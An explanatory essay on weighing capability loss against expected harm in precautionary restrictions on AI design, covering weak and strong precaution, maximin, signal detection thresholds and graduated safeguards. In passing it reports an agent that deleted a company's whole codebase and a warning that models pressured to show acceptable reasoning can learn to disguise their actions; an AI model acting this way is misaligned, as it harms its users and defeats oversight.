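# Capability Loss and Expected Harm in Precautionary Restrictions on AI Design

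## The question and the terms it uses

A design restriction is a rule or choice that limits how developers build, train or equip an AI system, or whether they build it at all. Governments impose some restrictions and companies adopt others voluntarily, usually to prevent harm. For example, a developer might leave texts about dangerous viruses out of a model's training data so that nobody can use the model to make a weapon. The model will then also be worse at biology and less useful to honest biologists. This side effect is called a capability loss. The term covers anything a system cannot do, or does worse, more slowly or at higher cost, because of a restriction, as well as the benefits lost as a result.

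People who argue about restrictions tend to start from the view either that a restriction sacrifices too much capability or that the possible harm is too great for the lost capability to matter. Both positions appear in the dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant kinds of thinking. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on developing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the condition for lifting the ban, which is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The condition sets no limit on how long the ban may last. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, answered that a moratorium by one country alone would "delay innovation,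 empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the loss in lives. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill many of them, so forgoing it is not a safe default. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as advocating acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari urged Congress in November 2026 to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence".

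### Kinds of restriction and forms of loss

Most design restrictions are much narrower than a ban. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name three properties that raise the risk from a system: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Both are easy to control. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could only drive. Systems that combine all three properties are the hard ones to control, so a designer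 can sometimes reduce the risk by removing one property while keeping most of the system's usefulness.

Restrictions on scale set a cap on the computing power used in training. The essay Keep the Future Human explains that such a cap is feasible because the only known route to powerful, general AI requires enormous and expensive computations, so in one sense "not doing them is easy". A cap also holds back everything a larger model would have learned, including harmless skills.

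Restrictions on goals and autonomy target agentic AI, which pursues goals by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. A common one is sandboxing, which limits how an agent can directly affect the world outside its test environment. Bengio and colleagues mention an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. An agent that can only propose changes for a person to approve could not have done that, but it also could not finish a long job while its owner sleeps.

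A developer can restrict knowledge by filtering the training data, as in the virus example, or by "machine unlearning", which is further training that suppresses a model's existing knowledge of a chosen subject. Restrictions on architecture concern how the system works inside. For example, a developer who wants a model to reason in text that people can read and check may have to give up some training methods. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model under pressure to produce acceptable-looking reasoning can learn to disguise what it is doing.

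Restrictions on access are a borderline case under the definition, because the full system exists but only some people may use it, or use all of it. The strictest version keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) inside the company. Once weights are published, anyone can modify them and no one can recall them, but outside researchers learn a lot from them, and publication keeps power from concentrating in a few firms. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limiting what goes into a model from holding back a finished model for testing. Holding it back delays public use but does not slow the growth of capability inside the laboratory.

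The resulting loss may be as small as one refused request, say for a laboratory protocol that serves both vaccine work and weapons work. It may appear as a lower test score, or as a higher computing bill because the restricted system needs more steps to reach the same answer. A benefit may also arrive some months late or, in the most extreme case, never arrive.

A drop in a model's test score and the value of the benefits people lose are different quantities that are easy to confuse. A model that drops five points on a hard science examination has lost something measurable, yet most of its users might never notice. Bengio and colleagues observe that people commonly ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries and ideas, and such work seldom needs the most intelligent model available. The value of the lost benefits is what should be weighed against expected harm, and the score gives some indication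 of that value but can be a poor guide to it.

A benefit that never arrives is the hardest to value because nobody sees it. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes a hypothetical regulator who has modern climate science and must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might well refuse because of global warming, and that refusal would have kept humanity from escaping general scarcity. Nobody in the early 1800s could have estimated the probability of either outcome. Capability loss can be just as uncertain as harm, though uncertainty about harm gets most of the attention in debates over precaution.

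### The basic comparison

Expected harm is the sum, over the possible bad outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity. If a system has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage and no other way of going wrong, its expected harm is $5 million. A restriction seldom brings the figure to zero, and what remains is the residual harm. Write H₀ for the expected harm without the restriction, H₁ for the residual harm, L for the capability loss and C for the cost of enforcement. The restriction is worth having when

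H₀ − H₁ > L + C

L is also an expected value, so a benefit that had a one-in-three chance of arriving counts for a third of its worth. C covers inspectors and monitoring software, and it should also cover the side effects of enforcement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2026) supports what he calls "capability restraint", but one of his main worries is that international versions of it tend to concentrate power.

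Take an invented case. A company sells a model that helps chemists plan how to make compounds. It could filter the most dangerous chemistry out of the training data. The yearly figures look like this:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster costing $20 billion | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a small incident costing $100 million | 10% | 8% |
| Expected harm | $210 million | $48 million |

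The filter removes $162 million of expected harm a year. Suppose customers lose $90 million a year from slower research and abandoned products, and maintaining the filter costs $12 million. The restriction then costs $102 million a year, leaving a net benefit of $60 million.

If the chance of disaster were half as high, at 0.5% without the filter and 0.1% with it, and everything else stayed the same, the filter would reduce expected harm from $110 million to $28 million. That $82 million reduction is too small to justify the filter, so the company should drop it. The filter is worth keeping only if the chance of disaster without it is above about 0.6%. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 0.5% from 1% for a disaster that has never happened, and much of the dispute about AI restrictions involves differences of this kind.

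The decision whether to restrict a system can also be wrong in two ways. The false alarm cost is the loss from restricting a system that would have been safe. At the original figures, there would have been no disaster in 99 years out of 100 even without a filter, and in each of those years the company and its customers pay most of the $102 million for nothing. The missed danger cost is the loss from allowing a system that turns out to be dangerous, here $20 billion in a single year. Multiplying each cost by its probability puts the two on one scale. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $200 million, though many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble.

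The test-score problem also affects estimates of harm. A model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, but the harm from that capability depends on who asks, what else they need and what stands in their way. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, reported from an expert meeting on risk tiers that quantitative risk models show what risks a system poses, "instead of simply whether a harmful capability exists". These models also show how much each safeguard reduces expected harm, which is the H₀ − H₁ of the comparison. Where the numbers are unavailable, the group recommends systematic qualitative modelling. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Thresholds are easier to check than expected harm, but they don't estimate how much harm a capability would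 cause.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of widely differing rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a serious danger. It comes from environmental policy.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard example of the weak form. Under this principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." against environmental degradation.

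The strong form comes from the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, produced by the Wingspread Conference, a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. The statement applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and places the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

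Rio applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, while Wingspread applies to any threat of harm. Rio also sets a loose condition on cost. "Cost-effective" might mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs, which repeats the basic comparison, or only that no cheaper measure gives the same protection. Wingspread deliberately has no such condition. According to the convener's account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), participants complained that regulators who rely on risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis tend to presume a new product safe and leave its victims to prove the damage afterwards. Cost still enters indirectly, because the statement also requires an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action", and it is difficult to compare alternatives without noticing what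 each one gives up.

The burden of proof matters most when the probabilities are in doubt. Suppose nobody can tell whether the chemistry model's chance of causing disaster is 0.5% or 1%. Under Rio, the company cannot use that uncertainty as a reason to delay the filter. But Rio does not shift the burden of proof, so whoever wants the filter must still show that it is worth its cost, and at 0.5% it is not. Under Wingspread, the company must show that its model is harmless. It cannot do so at either figure, and it cannot avoid the filter by pointing to the $90 million of lost research. The strong form therefore settles a case that would otherwise be close, which appeals to people who fear irreversible harm but also leads critics to say that it would paralyse decisions.

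Writers on AI do not always make clear which form of the precautionary principle they mean. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that when the severity of a harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, "the precautionary principle must be applied", but it explains this as proceeding "with sufficient caution", which someone who accepts only the weak form could also support. European courts have taken a middle position, which permits governments to restrict but does not oblige them to. In the case law that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites, the principle "justifies" restrictive measures when studies remain inconclusive and a real likelihood of harm persists, provided that the measures are "non-discriminatory and objective".

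### Three claims about capability loss

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish the claims that capability loss matters, that it matters a great deal, and that it is decisive.

The claim that capability loss counts is a weak one, since a decision that ignores what people give up is incomplete. Supporters of restriction mostly agree. Bengio and colleagues write that designing safe systems "will always require some tradeoffs with genuinely useful capabilities", and Carlsmith grants that even a perfectly run slowdown "isn't costless". He criticises fellow advocates who talk as though restraint would be worth it at a 1% risk of catastrophe or less, regardless of how fast safety was improving. Some rules, however, exclude the loss entirely. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as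 possible" through design and development. According to *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, this standard "leaves no room for considerations of cost".

How much the capability loss matters depends on its size, which varies from one restriction to another. The loss would be enormous if superintelligence could prevent most of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites and the restriction kept it from doing so. The loss is close to zero for a shared filter that keeps child abuse images out of training data, since no developer gains from having them. A conclusion about one case can't be applied to the other.

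The claim that the loss is decisive goes much further, because it means the loss would settle the matter however great the harm. Few people defend this when pressed. A forum writer, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, calls never developing superintelligence a fate worse than "even a moderate existential risk", and by writing "moderate" concedes that a large enough risk would change the answer. In Bostrom's calculation, it is best never to launch if the initial danger is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress. The American Enterprise Institute's point about China is a different objection. If a rival builds the same system anyway, the restriction prevents less harm than promised, which would be a reason to doubt it even if there were no capability loss.

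A very great harm justifies a large loss of capability to the extent that the restriction reduces the harm, and a milder measure may reduce it nearly as much with less loss. Inferring that the loss does not matter because the harm is very great therefore has the same flaw as the opposite inference.

Capability loss comes close to settling the question only when it exceeds the entire expected harm. A restriction cannot remove more harm than there is, so the loss then outweighs the benefit however well the restriction works. In the chemistry example, with its original figures, the filter would have to cost customers more than $210 million a year for this to happen. Rejecting a restriction on these grounds therefore requires an estimate of the expected harm, or at least an upper limit on it.

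## When the precautionary principle calls for a restriction

Anyone who has figures for the capability loss and the expected harm can compare them directly. For AI, the figures are often missing or disputed, and lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding anyway. Some of these rules count capability loss in full, and one gives it almost no weight.

### Expected value without exact probabilities

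The basic comparison treats a dollar of lost benefit as equal to a dollar of damage, and it doesn't always need exact probabilities. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes a break-even analysis that can work when the possible values lie within known limits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits could be anything from $150 million to $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, banning a technology that does $500 million of damage would be a mistake if its benefits are at least $600 million, however uncertain their upper limit is.

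The method fails when the limits are too wide. Sunstein's example is a technology whose costs and benefits both range from zero to $900 billion or more, with no way to tell which values are likelier. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein rejects the old suggestion to treat all the outcomes as equally likely. He considers it arbitrary because ignorance gives no more reason to assume equal probabilities than unequal ones. The probabilities would also depend on how one lists the outcomes. Someone who lists "disaster" and "no disaster" gets a 50% chance of disaster, but splitting disaster into accident and misuse raises it to 67%.

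### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with two options. Under option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and under option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B because getting a slap on the wrist is less bad than getting shot.

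Suppose an AI system could cause 1,000 units of harm and restricting it would give up benefits worth 5 units. Maximin favours the restriction, and would still favour it if the loss were 50 or even 900 units, because only the worst outcome of each option counts and 900 is less than 1,000.

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, recommended it only when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the minimum the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be credible. He thought climate change met them because it is too complex for reliable probabilities, its harms may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. The philosopher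 Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists a further condition in Gardiner's proposal, that the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe. A company that pauses its own work while its rivals continue does not meet this condition.

For capability loss, the important condition is that the chooser cares little about further gains. Anyone using maximin must first establish this condition, which amounts to saying that the capability loss is small, so maximin cannot itself show that the loss is unimportant. Bostrom's argument that superintelligence might prevent a large share of the world's deaths directly contradicts the condition.

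Critics add that the rule is trivial where it does apply. Sunstein remarks that people who can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1 might as well pay it. He thinks real disputes are rarely like this, and that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Steel similarly objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision, on which many rules agree, so they give little guidance about which rule to follow when the decision is hard. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that precautionary practices, such as those in navigation, can be ranked from weak to strong.

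The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, nevertheless defends maximin for AI. He argues that regulators have long acted on risks they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change, and that restricting a technology is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. His example of a good law is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The capability loss from such a law is fairly small, which keeps his case close to Gardiner's conditions. The same argument would be much harder to make for a ban. Tokson accepts that a regulation may be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it impedes probably outweigh the uncertain harms.

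There are also milder versions of worst-case reasoning. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes two grounds for it: ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable, and risk-avoidance, which can give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. She prefers risk-avoidance, and also shows how to modify these views so that the worst case gets more weight but not all of it. Under such a rule, a loss of 900 would rightly count heavily against a restriction.

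### Sunstein's catastrophe principle and Steel's tests

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two reasons support correcting an estimate of expected harm upwards or acting on it sooner, but they don't reduce the weight given to capability loss. Only the third could justify using maximin. Sunstein's article *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in four situations, one of which is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but conventional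 cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them in that situation.

Steel starts from proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He observes that the precautionary principle has many versions, each stating how much must be known about a danger, how bad the danger must be, and what precaution follows. He then sets two tests. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

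One version of the precautionary principle requires banning any activity that might cause many deaths. Under this version, AI for medical research should be banned because it might produce something lethal. But the ban might also cause many deaths by delaying treatments, so the same version also requires rejecting the ban, which therefore fails the consistency test. A more demanding version would restrict an activity only where scientific evidence shows that it could cause mass deaths. This version might support removing weapons-related virology from a model's training data if there were evidence that the material helps attackers and no comparable evidence that removing it would cause deaths on the same scale.

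Under Steel's tests, capability loss can block a restriction if the loss is a harm of the kind that the chosen version of the precautionary principle is meant to prevent. A smaller loss affects only the choice between measures. A restriction could therefore be very expensive without killing anyone and still pass both tests if no cheaper precaution were available. Choosing a version that also covers serious economic damage could close this gap, but fewer restrictions would then be consistent.

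### How strong the evidence has to be

A developer can usually test a system before deciding whether to restrict it, but the tests can miss a dangerous system or flag a safe one. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, accounts for these errors with signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions from noisy measurements.

Let p be the probability, before testing, that the system is dangerous. Let F be the false alarm cost and M the missed danger cost, each measured as how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. The developer then obtains some evidence E. Leaving out a factor that is the same for both choices, the expected costs of error are:

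Restricting: (1 − p) × P(E if safe) × F

Allowing: p × P(E if dangerous) × M

The developer should restrict when the cost of allowing is the larger of the two. Rearranging gives

P(E if dangerous) / P(E if safe) > (1 − p) × F / (p × M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. The right side is the threshold that the likelihood ratio must exceed.

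Suppose p is 1% and M is 1,000. If F is 5, the right side is 0.99 × 5 / (0.01 × 1,000), or 0.495. Having no evidence is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1, which is above 0.495, so the developer should restrict the system even without evidence. If F is 50, the right side is 4.95, so the developer should allow the system unless a test gives a result at least about five times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Such a result would raise the probability of danger from 1% to nearly 5%. Without evidence, the decision changes from restricting to allowing when F rises above about 10.

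Capability loss makes up most of F and also reduces M, because restricting a dangerous system gives up its benefits too. If a restriction causes a loss of F whether or not the system is dangerous, and prevents all of a possible harm D, then M equals D − F. With no evidence, the formula simplifies to p × D > F, which is the basic comparison of expected harm with capability loss.

Kaivanto mainly asks when a regulator should stop waiting for evidence. The answer depends on the costs and on how well the tests separate dangerous systems from safe ones. Discriminability, written d′, measures this separation as the gap between the average scores of dangerous and safe systems, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0.2, a dangerous system gets a more alarming score than a safe one 56% of the time, barely better than chance. At a d′ of 1 the figure is 76%, and at 2 it is 92%.

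Each set of costs has a best cut-off score, above which the regulator should restrict a system. In the red zone, the cut-off is so low that practically every system exceeds it, so the regulator should restrict at once. In the green zone, practically no system exceeds it, so the regulator should allow the system at once. In the amber zone between them, the regulator should wait and monitor. In Kaivanto's illustration, the red and green zones begin where the chance of a test result that points the other way falls below about 0.3%. The results below apply the formula with that margin to the two examples, and each percentage is the share of systems that the regulator would restrict at the best cut-off.

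| Quality of the tests | False alarm cost 5 | False alarm cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (d′ = 0.2) | Red: over 99.9% of safe and dangerous systems | Green: almost none of either |
| Fair (d′ = 1) | Amber: 58% of safe systems, 89% of dangerous ones | Amber: 2% of safe systems, 14% of dangerous ones |
| Good (d′ = 2) | Amber: 26% of safe systems, 91% of dangerous ones | Amber: 4% of safe systems, 58% of dangerous ones |

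With poor tests, the decision depends only on the costs. With fair or good tests, restricting is still the right default at a false alarm cost of 5, but a reassuring result can justify lifting the restriction. Better tests therefore reduce the capability loss as well as the harm. Kaivanto also uses the model to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the science behave as if d′ were zero, so even a tiny difference in how they see the costs leads some to choose red and others green.

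The model also shows why weak precaution is worth stating even though few people openly demand certainty before acting. By convention, many scientists report an effect only if there is less than a 5% chance of seeing such a result when no effect exists. This limits false alarms but ignores the harm from a missed danger. With a fair test, a regulator who followed the convention would catch only 26% of dangerous systems, compared with 89% at the best cut-off for a false alarm cost of 5. Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for this mismatch, and argues that it would be unnecessary if scientists and policy makers all combined probabilities with costs.

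This analysis requires numbers for p, F and M, and Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups will contest them. The possible uses of general-purpose models are also so open-ended that nobody can list all the losses a wrong decision could cause. Kaivanto concludes that regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under a regulator's supervision, can keep a particular application of AI in the amber zone but are poorly suited to the underlying models. For those models, the formula is more useful for identifying which assumption a decision depends on than for calculating an answer.

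### The risks of restricting

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing". It forbids inaction, stringent regulation and everything in between, since each creates some risk. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he grants that precaution can work as a kind of insurance and draw attention to neglected problems, but insists that "risks are on all sides of social situations". He thinks people overlook this partly because of "system neglect", a failure to attend to the wider effects of regulation.

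Strong precaution can even block a safer product. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* imagines that paper mills could replace chlorine with a new bleaching agent at no cost. According to the essay, the mills should clearly switch, even though fully studying the new chemical would take years. A rule that treats new things as harmful until someone proves otherwise would stop them or, at best, provide no guidance.

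Researchers have measured the harm done by one precaution, Japan's nuclear shutdown. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan stopped its nuclear power stations and replaced their output with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people used less electricity as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered the deaths from the accident itself. That comparison does not prove the shutdown wrong, because the shutdown could not undo the accident. Its benefit was any deaths it prevented by avoiding another accident, and nobody can observe that number. But the study shows that losing a useful technology can lead to deaths, and that researchers can sometimes estimate how many.

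Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's objection to AI. It notes that AI has helped develop vaccines and predict the shapes of proteins, and concludes that nobody can currently judge whether AI's dangers or the loss of its benefits would be worse.

Steel's consistency test answers the paralysis objection by taking a precaution's side effects into account and rejecting the precaution only if those effects are enough to trigger the same version of the principle. This is a better reply than two others. One common reply is to apply precaution only to dangers that pass a fixed standard of evidence, but Steel shows that this fails because the precaution's side effects may pass the same standard. Another is to consider only the danger at hand. On this view, when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics as a precaution against infection, the spread of resistant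 bacteria is a separate question. Steel answers that there is no good reason to disregard a plausible and serious effect of one's own decision.

Kaivanto counts the side effects against the restriction, which raises F and lowers M. One of Kaivanto's examples is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, some contributed to global warming, and some were much more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. Each of these effects weakens the case for the phase-out by a definite amount without necessarily defeating it. Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against strong precaution but not against a rule that weighs the risks on both sides.

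### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

When expected harm is weighed against capability loss, anyone can justify a restriction by imagining a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Suppose someone claims that a chess program has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a quadrillion units of harm. The expected harm is then a million units, and the formula would justify almost any restriction on chess programs.

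One answer is to ignore risks whose probability is below some minimum. Philosophers have found several problems with such minimums, and Kaivanto's model also counts against them, because its cut-off depends on probability, cost and the quality of the evidence together, so no single probability is negligible in every case.

A more promising reply is that speculation works in both directions. Perhaps the chess program will lead to a disaster, but perhaps restricting it will prevent a discovery that would have averted one. If there is no evidence for either possibility, neither deserves more weight. A danger should affect the decision only when there is some reason to think it more likely if the system goes ahead than if it doesn't, which is roughly Gardiner's requirement of a credible threat. This excludes purely imaginary dangers, but it doesn't help with a danger that is supported by weak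 but real evidence and whose possible harm is enormous. Anyone who follows expected value has to give such a danger great weight.

Supporters of AI restrictions usually deny relying on tiny probabilities. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He also explains how to estimate this risk by multiplying the chances that someone develops AI with greater general capabilities than people, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that extinction follows. He offers precedents for each step, such as chess programs that outplay people, AI systems that have acted against their designers' intentions, and species that humans have wiped out.

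The precedents make the estimate better than a guess, but multiplying the three chances magnifies disagreement about them. If each chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product could range from 0.1% to 12.5%. If a missed danger counts as a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm as a loss of 5, a restriction would require evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 5 when the product is 0.1%, but only above 0.035 when it is 12.5%. Two people could therefore agree on the method and on both losses and still reach opposite decisions.

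### One release or the whole series

The verdict can also depend on how many decisions one considers together. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem in the article *Time for Caution*, and Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies it to AI. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last and add very little to the risk of extinction. Judged alone, it does not trigger the precautionary principle, and its benefits favour release. But the combined risk from all the releases may be large enough to justify stopping. The principle does not specify whether to judge releases individually or together.

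Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each release has a 0.05% chance. Every release would be allowed, but after a hundred of them, the chance that at least one has led to catastrophe is about 4.9%, nearly five times the limit. Watching for the release that crosses the threshold would not help much. As Vredenburgh explains, following Thoma, the threshold is likely to be vague, and one more release never seems to make the difference.

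The problem is less severe for a rule that weighs expected harm against benefits. Suppose a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, and each release carries an expected harm of 0.5. A release that brings 2 units of benefit is worth having, and so are a hundred of them, which together bring 200 units of benefit and about 49 of expected harm. If each release brings only 0.3 units of benefit, neither one release nor a hundred is worth having. Adding up small risks creates a conflict mainly for rules that ignore a risk until it reaches a fixed level.

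But risks do not always simply add up. Vredenburgh is also concerned with dangers that build up as companies, governments and armies come to depend on interconnected AI systems. She compares them to a financial crisis. Over several decades, deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve. Each reduction seemed harmless because a bank in difficulty could borrow from another, but eventually reserves fell so low that a shock could bring down the system. Testing one AI model on its own would miss this kind of danger. The regulator would have to estimate how much the model weakens the system it joins, much as central banks now run stress tests. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a broad view, given their short-sightedness about climate change.

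### The innovation principle

Opponents of precaution favour the innovation principle, which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should encourage them and add safeguards where necessary. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, defends this principle. The harms ITIF attributes to precaution include slower and more expensive development, lower quality, higher prices, less economic growth and weaker national security. ITIF recommends pilot programmes and wants regulators to hold AI and people to the same performance standard.

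The philosopher Max More gave the idea a broader basis in his "proactionary principle". He regards the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, perhaps critical, to humanity. He argues that anyone who proposes a restriction should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, count the lost opportunities as well as the direct costs, and keep the measure in proportion to the danger. He also argues that, historically, the most useful inventions were neither obvious nor well understood when they first appeared. If he is right, estimates of capability loss will tend to be too low, because they leave out uses that nobody has thought of yet. Estimates of expected harm will also tend to be too low, because they leave out harms that nobody has thought of.

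Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible. Weak innovation means counting the loss from a false alarm in full, and weak precaution means doing the same for a missed danger. Both losses appear in the same formula, so a regulator who follows it can restrict in the red zone and allow in the green zone without contradiction. An early European version of the innovation principle, which an industry group promoted from 2013, fits this reading because it required only that EU institutions fully assess and address the effect of their proposals on innovation.

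The strong forms of the precautionary and innovation principles conflict. Kaivanto quotes an environmental campaigner, Brent Blackwelder, who told the US Senate in 2002 that risky activities should stop until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this demands complete certainty, a higher standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kaivanto considers ITIF's position the mirror image of Blackwelder's. A co-author of its report said that "speculative concerns" should not "hold back the concrete benefits AI can bring", which, taken literally, would give no weight to a danger until someone had proved it. The comparison may be a little unfair to ITIF, because its definition of the innovation principle leaves room for guardrails, although the quoted sentence does not.

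### What makes the loss or the harm decisive

Blackwelder's demand involves what psychologists call a protected value, something a person will not trade for any amount of anything else. A person might hold, for instance, that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. In the formula, this makes M infinite. The right side then falls to zero, and the restriction is justified however much is lost and however improbable the danger. Someone who treats the freedom to innovate the same way makes F infinite, and no evidence of danger can justify a restriction. Two people who hold these opposite values have nothing to negotiate about, and better tests would not bring them closer. Even someone who holds only one such value faces a problem, because a restriction may itself threaten the thing they refuse to trade. A person who puts infinite value on preventing extinction, for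 example, has to consider that AI might cause an extinction or prevent one.

For everyone else the costs are finite, and one of them is decisive only when no obtainable evidence could reverse the decision. Take the earlier figures, a 1% chance of danger and a cost of 1,000 for missing a danger, and suppose that no available test can give a result more than ten times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, or the reverse. If the false alarm cost is below about 1, the developer should restrict the system whatever the tests show. If it is above about 101, no test result could justify a restriction. The costs of 5 and 50 both fall between these limits, so a strong enough test result could reverse either decision.

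## How a graduated hierarchy of measures changes the comparison

Most of the comparisons so far have been between one restriction and no restriction. A developer or regulator usually has more choices, such as warning users, filtering a model's answers, limiting who may use it, or not building it. A graduated hierarchy orders these measures from mild to severe, and each step needs a stronger justification than the one before. This makes a ban harder to justify, because a milder measure might already prevent most of the harm.

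### A ban against safeguards

Suppose a system brings benefits worth 60 and has an expected harm of H. Safeguards would cost 5 and remove 80% of the harm. A ban would remove all of it and give up the 60. The net value of each option is:

Doing nothing: 60 − H

Safeguards: 55 − 0.2H

Ban: 0

The ban beats doing nothing once H exceeds 60, but the safeguards beat doing nothing once H exceeds 6.25. The ban beats the safeguards only when the harm they leave, 0.2H, is greater than 55, which means H must exceed 275. For any H between 60 and 275, a campaigner can correctly show that a ban is better than doing nothing and still be wrong to recommend it, because the safeguards are better than both. If H is 200, doing nothing is worth −140, the ban 0 and the safeguards 15.

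Supporters of safeguards can make the same mistake. If H is 400, a ban is better than safeguards by 25, even though safeguards are better than doing nothing by 315. The basic comparison works for each step if it counts only the extra harm the stricter measure removes and the extra loss it causes.

The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work:

| Share of harm the safeguards remove | Safeguards beat doing nothing when H exceeds | A ban beats safeguards when H exceeds |
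|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 69 |
| 50% | 10 | 110 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 275 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 5,500 |

Safeguards that remove less than about 8% of the harm are never the best choice, so the comparison is again between a ban and doing nothing. The more dangerous the system, the more effective safeguards must be to make a ban unnecessary. They must remove 72.5% of the harm if H is 200, 94.5% if it is 1,000 and 99.45% if it is 10,000. For the greatest dangers, the argument about a ban is therefore largely about whether anyone can show that safeguards work that well.

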